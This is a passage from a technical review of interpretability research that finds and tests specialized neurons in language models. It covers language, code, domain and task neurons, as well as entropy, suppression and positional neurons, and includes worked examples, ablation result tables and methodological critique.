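Neuron E is active at least six times as often on Chinese as on any other language. Its shares of activation across four languages are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which gives an entropy of 1.19 bits. Neuron F is equally active on two languages but has lower entropy, so LAPE ranks it as more language-specific than E. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE counts a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages.

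Neuron G has the same shares as E and therefore the same entropy, but it fails the threshold. Any neuron that detects a single French word would also fail, however reliable it is, because no word makes up half of a text. LAPE therefore selects neurons that are active through most of a text in some language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds.

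LAPE also ignores the size of an activation. In gated models, Tang and colleagues call a neuron active if the gate's output is above zero, whatever the linear factor is. In the first section's example, a gate product of 2 and a linear product of −3 gave an activation of −5.3, and LAPE would count the neuron as active. When a gate product of −1 gave an activation of +0.8, LAPE would count the neuron as inactive.

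The procedure selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in Llama 2 70B. English had only 836, while the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons. The comparison itself could also explain the low count, because a neuron that English depends on does not count as English-specific if the other languages use it too. About 7,000 of the selected neurons were in the second layer, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues propose that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the late layers convert it back into words.

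They then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
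| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language scored lowest when its own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons made little difference. Related languages were much harder to separate. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

Some of the damage may affect which language the model writes in more than its ability to understand or reason. Without its neurons for simplified Chinese, the model stayed on topic when answering a question about climbing Everest, but it wrote in traditional characters mixed with English sentences. The reverse intervention fits this reading. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their average activation for that language, the share of Indonesian questions the model answered in Indonesian rose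 from 40 to 99 percent.

### Average precision

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, scored neurons by how well their activations sort texts by language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged a neuron's activation over the tokens of each text, and sorted the 3,000 texts from highest to lowest. If $P(k)$ is the proportion of the top $k$ texts that are in the target language, and $n_+$ is the number of texts in that language, then

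$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{text } k \text{ is in the target language}} P(k) .$$

Suppose two of six texts are French, and a neuron ranks them first and third. The proportion of French texts is 1 up to the first position and 2/3 up to the third, so the average precision is the mean of the two, 0.83. If the French texts came fifth and sixth, the average precision would be the mean of 1/5 and 2/6, or 0.27. In Kojima and colleagues' dataset, a random order gives about 0.17, and ranking all the target-language texts last gives about 0.09.

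For each language, one method selects the 1,000 units with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, since an unusually low activation can also identify a language. Including the lowest scores also suits gated neurons, whose sign is arbitrary, because flipping the sign reverses the order in which a neuron ranks the texts. However, average precision depends only on that order, so a neuron that averages 0.51 on every French text and 0.50 on every other text scores a perfect 1 for French, although the difference is probably too small to affect later layers.

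Average precision and LAPE treat shared neurons differently. Neuron F would have an average precision of only about 0.5 for Chinese, because about half of its top-ranked texts would be Japanese. Average precision therefore favours neurons specific to one language, so the sets for different languages tend not to overlap. Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5 percent for every pair of languages. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, Chinese and Japanese shared 27 of 2,000 units, while two random sets would share about 18. LAPE does not exclude shared neurons, so Tang and colleagues could find a larger overlap, a quarter, for the same two languages.

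Papers also differ in what they count as a neuron. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in Llama 2 7B, which has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. Their total matches the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks.

Kojima and colleagues fixed all 2,000 units at their median value for the target language, instead of removing them, and let the model write without a prompt. Averaged over the six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9 to 88 percent in XGLM-564M and from 12 to 93 percent in BLOOM-1.7B, another multilingual model, but only from 15 to 36 percent in Llama 2 7B. The texts could still be poor. One Spanish example was a list of South American countries, several of them repeated. These results show that the units can set the output language, which is weaker than showing that the model needs them to use the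 language well.

By both scores, most language-specific neurons are in the first and last layers. Li and Yanaka (2026), in *NeuronMoE*, found the same pattern using average precision in Llama-3.2-3B, where the first layer had 342 units specific to English or Greek and layer 10 had seven. They used these counts to decide how many experts to add to each layer when extending the model to Greek. Their model needed 49 added experts, compared with 84 for an earlier method, and scored 0.4 to 2.8 points lower on four Greek tests.

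### Relevance instead of activity

A neuron can be active throughout Vietnamese text without the model needing it for Vietnamese. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore replaces activation with *relevance*, an estimate of how much a neuron contributed to the output. It divides the model's output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. Each neuron gets one relevance value per text. CRANE then computes the kurtosis of these values separately for each language, rescales it within each layer, and selects neurons whose rescaled kurtosis is high for the target language.

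The use of kurtosis is questionable because it measures the shape of a distribution, not its size. A neuron that contributed strongly and equally to every Vietnamese text would have a low score, while one that contributed almost nothing to most texts and a little to a few would have a high score.

To measure specificity, Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero and recorded the drop in performance $\Delta$ for each language, counting any improvement as zero. If $\ell$ is the target language and $S_\ell$ its original score, then

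$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{\ell' \neq \ell}\Delta_{\ell'}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell},$$

and *LangSpec-F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice tests, with accuracy in percent.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
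| CRANE, for English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| CRANE, for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| LAPE, for Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |

Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons reduced performance by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, the next largest drop. Precision is 14.9/25.5 = 0.58 and recall is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, so their harmonic mean is 0.47. Removing LAPE's neurons had almost no effect, and their scores never exceeded 0.04. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can be active without being necessary.

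Removing CRANE's neurons does more damage, but the neurons are not very specific to one language. Removing the Chinese set hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random neurons gave a better score for Chinese than removing CRANE's. These tests have four answer options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Without the "English" neurons, the model lost 11.0 of its 20.8 points above chance in English and 9.1 of its 12.2 in Vietnamese. In the chat version of the model, removing the same English neurons lowered the grade for open-ended Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 3.2, while removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered it only to 4.9.

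LangSpec-F1 can also be high when an intervention damages every language. If an intervention reduced three languages from equal scores to zero, precision would be 0.5 and recall 1. The resulting LangSpec-F1 of 0.67 would be higher than any that Le and Li report.

### Programming languages

LAPE seems to work poorly for programming languages, which share many constructs such as loops. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) used it to find language-specific units in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the "Java" units raised the share of Java problems the model solved within three attempts from 49.4 to 51.5 percent, and removing the "Python" units reduced performance on JavaScript far more than on Python.

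Yin and colleagues proposed the *programming language specialization* (PLS) score instead. For unit $n$ and language $L$, it is the average over code samples $s$ of

$$|a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right| ,$$

where $a_n$ is the unit's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's prediction error. This is activation times gradient with both signs removed. A unit qualifies if its score for one language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and if it ranks in the top 1 percent. Suppose a unit has an average absolute activation of 2 in every language, with a gradient of 0.3 on Go and 0.1 on the rest. Its scores are roughly 0.6 and 0.2, so it counts as a Go unit, although its activity is the same in every language and LAPE would not select it.

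The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved after Yin and colleagues set the selected units to zero. They counted units in both attention and feed-forward blocks.

| Units set to zero | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| C++ | 2,290 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
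| Python | 4,656 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Go | 315 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |

The clearest result is for Go, where removing 315 units left the model almost unable to write working code but barely affected its Java or Python. Those units may not contain most of what the model learned about Go. A program with one piece of required syntax wrong fails every test, so losing a few units that produce that syntax could bring the score close to zero.

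The Python units were much less specific, since removing them hurt JavaScript almost as much as Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, removing the 9,400 Python units left JavaScript nearly intact and lowered Python accuracy from 76.8 to 43.9 percent. Removing 9,400 random units lowered Python accuracy to 54.9 percent, so much of the damage came from the number of units removed.

### Domains that are decodable but not removable

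*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found very large and specific effects with a score based on activity alone, although the other evidence so far seems to favour scores that include an effect on the output. For each feed-forward neuron, the study averaged the absolute activation on each of four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and code) and computed each kind's share of the total. Neuron D from the first section would have a share of 0.5 for code. The study left out the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest overall activity, then removed the 2 percent with the highest share for each kind of text.

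They measured the damage in nats, the unit of prediction error when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An increase of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by 2.7. Removing a domain's own neurons raised its error more than removing random neurons did, by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B. The average effect on the other domains was at most 0.06 nats in either direction. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, the increase was 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 5,300.

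Neurons chosen by activity mattered a lot here but little in Le and Li's tests, perhaps partly because the types of test differed. Armstrong and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, measured how well the model predicts text in a language, which requires producing the right words. A multiple-choice test only requires the letter of the right answer. This can't explain everything, because Le and Li also found no clear effect of LAPE's neurons on open-ended Vietnamese answers. Another difference is that Armstrong and colleagues used the size of the activation, while LAPE uses only its frequency. This may matter less, because when Tang and colleagues tried a version of LAPE with average activation values, it separated languages less cleanly.

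Armstrong and colleagues repeated the procedure with four school and university subjects, all in English: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations with more than 85 percent accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.6 for any subject, whereas 0.65 to 1.14 percent of neurons did for the language and code domains. At least 99 percent of neurons had a maximum share of 0.39 or less, where 0.25 means no preference.

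A classifier can decode a subject without specialized neurons by adding up many weak preferences. Suppose 1,000 neurons are each slightly more active on biology than on history, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and vary independently. A classifier using one neuron would identify the subject correctly only 52 percent of the time, but one using the sum of all 1,000 would be correct about 94 percent of the time. Removing the 20 neurons with the strongest preference would hardly change the accuracy.

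Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage from removing subject neurons as flat across subjects, but their results suggest a moderate preference. Removing a subject's own neurons lowered accuracy on it by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 more than removing random neurons did, and accuracy on the other subjects by 0.031 to 0.076. These values are almost certainly fractions, since the tests have only about 1,000 questions in total. If so, they equal 12 to 18 percentage points for the subject itself and 3 to 8 for the others. This preference is far weaker than the one for languages, where the ratio was at least 37 to 1. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because the language result is based on prediction error, which can rise by several nats, and accuracy cannot fall far below chance.

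They conclude that specialized neurons form only where the training data uses separate sets of tokens. This fits their results, since Chinese and English have few tokens in common and biology and history have many. However, they did not vary the training data, and the neurons they found may mostly detect Chinese characters or Spanish words.

Specificity also depends on which domains a study includes. The code neurons looked perfectly specific to code among the four kinds of text, but Armstrong and colleagues found that removing them also hurt performance on arithmetic word problems written in English. Llama-3.2-3B solved 37.3 percent of the problems intact, 29.3 percent with random neurons removed and 5.3 percent with the code neurons removed. In the other two models, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points more than removing random neurons did. With only 150 problems,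 differences of a few points are noise, but these are much larger.

### Functional localizers

Brain researchers have a standard way of finding specialized regions that does not need a long list of categories. A *functional localizer* contrasts two conditions that differ in one respect, such as sentences and strings of made-up words, and selects the parts of the brain that respond more to one than the other. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words from such an experiment. They ranked units by Welch's t-statistic,

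$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{sent} - \bar{a}_{non}}{\sqrt{s_{sent}^2/n_{sent} + s_{non}^2/n_{non}}} ,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean activation in each condition, $s^2$ the variance and $n$ the number of stimuli. If a unit averages 2 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, $t$ is about 5.5. Unlike the class selectivity index, this measure works with negative activations, because it divides the difference by its variability and not by the sum of the responses.

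The top 1 percent of units responded to new material much as the human language network does. They were most active on sentences, less active on scrambled words and grammatical nonsense, and even less active on scrambled nonsense. They were also more active on sentences than on equations and C++ code.

Setting these units to zero severely impaired the models. Gemma-2B then continued "The quick brown fox" with fragments in several languages. Removing the same number of random units left its usual ending almost unchanged. Across ten models, removing just 0.125 percent of units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests. Scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical than on some tests of inference.

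The units were coordinates of the residual stream at the output of each transformer block, not feed-forward neurons. A few such coordinates have enormous values, and Qin and colleagues found that zeroing a handful of units can destroy a model's performance whatever the task. If some of those large coordinates responded differently to sentences and non-words, they could account for part of the damage, and a random sample of 0.125 percent of units would usually miss them. Random units with similarly large activations would be a better comparison.

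AlKhamissi and colleagues found much weaker evidence for units specialized in reasoning. They located candidate units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, then removed the top 1 percent and tested the models on mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. Specialized units should matter more for harder questions, but they did in only three of ten models. For social reasoning, they contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in four of ten models.

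The social localizer used only ten stories per condition, which may be enough for a brain scan but is very few for ranking more than 100,000 units. Some units will always rank in the top 1 percent, even if none really responds differently to the two kinds of story, so the selection could be largely noise. The negative results may therefore reflect a weak localizer rather than a lack of specialization.

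### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found much clearer specialization for reasoning by choosing neurons differently. It tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains that each engage a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language (such as subject-verb agreement), twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats), and nine tested social reasoning (such as how a person feels after losing a competition).

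Every task consisted of *minimal pairs*, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, the answer to "132 − 129 =" is 3, and the answer to "130 − 129 =" is 1. The researchers kept only pairs in which a model answered both versions correctly. They scored each feed-forward neuron by attribution patching, which here multiplies the difference in the neuron's activation between the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They computed this score at the last token before the answer and summed it over all pairs. The task's set consisted of the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

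Overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. At those averages, two lists of 1,000 neurons would share about 230 if the tasks were in the same domain and 58 if they were not. Two random lists would share only one, so even tasks in different domains overlap far more than chance would produce. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to the researchers' four groups.

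The ablation experiment tested whether one task's neurons matter for another task. The researchers gave the model a problem from the second task and applied counterfactual ablation, replacing the values of the first task's neurons with their values on an alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The researchers never tested a task by ablating its own neurons, which would have been circular.

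| Domain | Overlap within (%) | Overlap across (%) | Accuracy drop within | Accuracy drop on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the average of 25.9 points because it has the most tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points. The effect for social reasoning was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

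The language neurons were by far the most specific. When the 46-task study changed their values, its models still did nearly as well on reasoning tasks written in English, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' models could no longer do any task that required reading. The two results are compatible because the interventions differed. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed up to 1 percent of the residual stream's coordinates, while the 46-task study changed 0.1 percent of feed-forward neurons, and only to the values those neurons would have on a similar sentence.

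The size of the effects depends on the ablation method. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual ablation of formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points. The separation between domains also weakens as the neuron sets grow. With the top 5 percent of neurons, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them.

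### Could the tasks just look alike?

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because they use similar words. As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with the smallest GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. On reasoning problems, it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. They conclude that the division among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can reason. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, so a large model tested on tasks it fails would be a better control.

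They also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from shared words to a neural network's sentence vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best of the four measures scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for each kind of similarity, though the effect was smallest after controlling for the sentence vectors.

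These controls compare the questions but not the answers. The researchers scored neurons just before the answer, so two tasks could share neurons because both require a number, even if they involve different reasoning. All nine arithmetic tasks and several code tasks have numerical answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template with two solved examples. Testing versions of the same problem that require different kinds of answer would show how much of the overlap comes from the answer format.

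### Specialists by effect and specialists by activity

The 46-task study selected neurons by their estimated effect, so it does not show that selective activity predicts importance. The attribution score discards much of what an activity metric measures. If neuron A has its usual activation of 8 on both versions of a code problem, the difference is zero, so its score is zero. LAPE would rank it as a perfect specialist because it is active only on code. A neuron that is equally active in all four domains could still be in the set for arithmetic if its activation changes with the operands and affects which number the model gives.

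The researchers' "neurons for physical reasoning" are therefore neurons whose activation helps decide between answers such as "floats" and "sinks". Some may be active on every kind of text. A neuron can have a maximum share of 0.3, far below Armstrong and colleagues' threshold, and still decide the answer in only one domain. This may be one reason the researchers found specialization among tasks in English when Armstrong and colleagues found almost none, although the two studies also divided the tasks differently.

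## Functional roles read from a neuron's weights

A neuron's *functional role* is what it does in the model's computation, whatever the text is about, such as raising the logits of year tokens or making the model less confident. Every score in the last section needed a list of languages, subjects or tasks chosen in advance, but researchers can assign most functional roles from the neuron's weights without such a list.

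### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

As before, let $v$ be a neuron's output vector and $u_t$ the scoring vector of token $t$. If $\cos(v, u_t)$ is positive, a positive activation raises that token's score. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each neuron has that many cosines. Gurnee and colleagues sort neurons by the variance, *skew* and kurtosis of these cosines. Skew is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive if the extreme values are above the mean and negative if they are below it.

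The table gives these numbers for four invented neurons and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

| Role | Cosines | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.3 for ten tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.00009 | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Suppression | −0.3 for ten tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.00009 | −32 | about 1,000 |
| Partition | 0.05 for half, −0.05 for half | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | 0.001 for half, −0.001 for half | 0.000001 | 0 | 1 |

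The last two neurons have the same skew and kurtosis, so only the variance distinguishes a neuron that affects every token from one that affects hardly any.

In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, until suppression neurons largely replace them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in five training runs of GPT-2 medium and a similar one in five Pythia models.

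These roles don't describe when a neuron is active. Neurons that suppress years, for example, are active far more often when the next token is a year, so someone who looked only at their activations would probably conclude that they predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model gets a better-calibrated estimate by combining many neurons that raise or lower the same scores.

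A neuron's output vector can also affect a later attention head. Heads often direct all their attention to the first token of a text. In GPT-2 medium, the vector this token contributes to the median head's output is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A neuron that increases a head's attention to the first token therefore effectively switches the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of one such *attention deactivation neuron* from a head's input, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew, as predicted from the weights.

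### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons

Voita and colleagues used how often each neuron is active to identify the dead neurons and token detectors in the OPT models mentioned in the first section. The dead neurons were all in the first half of each model. In the 66-billion-parameter model, the token detectors in any one layer cover at most 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover more than 10,000, so different layers mostly detect different tokens.

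Surprisingly, more than 80 percent of these detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them, so they detect a token and then remove some of the information about it from the residual stream. Seeing this requires both the activations and the weights.

*Positional neurons* depend on where a token is in the text. If $f_p$ is the proportion of texts in which a neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is its average over all $T$ positions, the mutual information between activity and position is

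$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if $I$ exceeds 0.05, which is a fairly low threshold. A neuron active on 30 percent of tokens in the first half of each text and 70 percent in the second half would score about 0.08 with natural logarithms, although its activity would still depend mostly on other things. Some of the neurons they found follow position much more regularly. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active only in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. The larger models have no neurons of this kind.

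These definitions suit ReLU, which makes inactive neurons exactly zero. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher would have to choose a cutoff for "dead". Other design choices also affect the number of dead neurons. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalization after each block instead of before it, had none.

### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with some of the longest weight vectors in the model but the lowest variance of any neuron. This matches the last row of the first table. Training penalizes long weight vectors, so the neuron's weights should have shrunk if it did nothing.

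Some neurons are thought to lower the model's confidence through the final normalization step, just before the model computes token scores. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that doesn't directly affect any token's score, it increases the divisor in this step and shrinks all the scores together. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2, which give probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73 and 27 percent. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. Less confident predictions have higher entropy, so these are called *entropy neurons*.

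When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at higher values, the divisor and the entropy both rose sharply. A neuron with a nearly opposite output vector had the reverse effect. But they saw cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy, and they noted that setting an activation by hand does not show that the model uses the neuron this way.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism more directly. They ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream by how strongly each affects the token scores, and found that about the last dozen have almost no effect. Six entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. For each neuron, they then measured how much mean ablation changed the loss. If $x_{-i}$ is the final residual stream after ablation of neuron $i$, the total effect is

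$$\text{TE}_i = \text{average of } |L(x) - L(x_{-i})| .$$

The direct effect, $\text{DE}_i$, is the same quantity with the normalization divisor held at its original value. The share of the effect that depends on normalization is $1 - \text{DE}_i/\text{TE}_i$. If ablation changed the loss by 0.020 on average, but only by 0.005 with the divisor fixed, this share would be 75 percent.

For 100 random neurons, the direct and total effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

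Removing normalization is the most convincing test of the mechanism. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the variable divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and trained the models a little further so that they still worked. In GPT-2 medium, the same three neurons still had the weights of entropy neurons. Mean-ablating each one had raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one, so a neuron can evidently have these weights without affecting the loss. The effect of ablation also weakened in a control model that received the same extra training but kept normalization, so training accounts for some of the change.

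### How models use entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, one of GPT-2 small's strongest entropy neurons slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, a web page apparently misspells "mesotherapy" as "mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model confidently predicts the correct spelling, and the neuron reduces the loss from this mistake.

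The neuron matters most when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues showed the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on the second by up to 70 percent. The neuron's activation depends on *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Disabling three of them reduced the neuron's activation on the second copy almost to its level on the first.

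They also found *token frequency neurons*, which change the model's confidence by moving its predictions toward or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. One in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves predictions closer to the overall frequencies, because on average the model gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies. The neuron's weights show which tokens it affects, but not that the effect corrects an existing bias.

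Selectivity would not reveal an entropy neuron's role. Repetition occurs in texts on every subject, so a neuron that responds to it could score close to zero in a table of domains, like neuron C from the first section. Output length isn't enough to identify entropy neurons either. Most of the neurons with the longest weight vectors in GPT-2 medium respond mainly to the token that marks the start of a text, and *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have relatively short output vectors.

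### Conflicts between context and stored knowledge

Tighidet and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons limit copying from the context. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer followed the context (Italy), the model's stored knowledge (France) or neither. They then replaced the activations of 6 to 14 entropy neurons with their averages. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to following the context, with the average for random sets of neurons in brackets.

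| Model | Switched from stored knowledge | Switched from neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. Each model showed more copying than the random sets in one of the two columns, but only Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B switched from stored knowledge to the context more often than chance would explain. The overall effect was also small, since ablation changed the source of the answer in only 0.1 to 1.0 percent of prompts, counting switches in every direction.

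The mechanism predicts a small effect, because the models always gave their highest-scoring token and dividing all scores by the same number cannot change which one is highest. The switches must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens, which the label "entropy neuron" does not cover. The effect also depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activations with their averages changed the source in 0.5 percent of prompts, but setting them about three standard deviations above average changed it in 99.5 percent.

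### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The roles from the vocabulary depend only on a neuron's output vector, while the classes of Gerstner and Schütze also depend on that vector's cosines with the two input vectors of a gated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is at least 0.5. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, so values this high are very unlikely to arise by chance.

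| Class | Cosine of output and linear input | Absolute cosine of output and gate | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 | Strengthens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | At least 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Depletion | −0.5 or lower | At least 0.5 | Weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | −0.5 or lower | Below 0.5 | Weakens one direction if another is present |
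| Proportional change | Near 0 | At least 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the linear input |
| Orthogonal output | Near 0 | Below 0.5 | Writes in a direction that it does not detect |

Suppose a conditional neuron's gate product is 2, its linear input vector has length 1, and the stream's component along that vector is 3. SiLU maps 2 to about 1.76, and multiplying by 3 gives an activation of about 5.3. If the output vector has length 0.5 and points the same way as the linear input vector, the neuron adds about 2.6 to the component, which is enrichment. If it points the opposite way, the neuron subtracts about 2.6, which is depletion. When the component is −3, the activation is also negative, so enrichment still increases the component's magnitude and depletion reduces it.

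The word "conditional" can be misleading, because two perpendicular input vectors can both detect the same concept. If the gate vector is (1, 0), the linear vector is (0, 1) and the concept is (1, 1), both vectors have a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. It makes the neuron more precise, because a strong positive activation requires both vectors to have a positive dot product with the input. This may be why conditional neurons are much more common than unconditional ones.

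In Llama-3.2-3B, about half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write in a direction they detect, twice the proportion in the whole model. More than 80 percent of all such neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. The last few layers have fewer neurons that write in a direction they detect, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons. All 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied shift from enrichment toward depletion with depth. In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons with nearly opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the first quarter of the model. Gating could explain the difference, but GPT-2 also differs from the 12 models in its training data and size.

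Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related information, such as Dublin when the stream represents Ireland, and that depletion neurons remove what the final prediction does not need. They left the ablations that could test this to future work.

### How many neurons have a role

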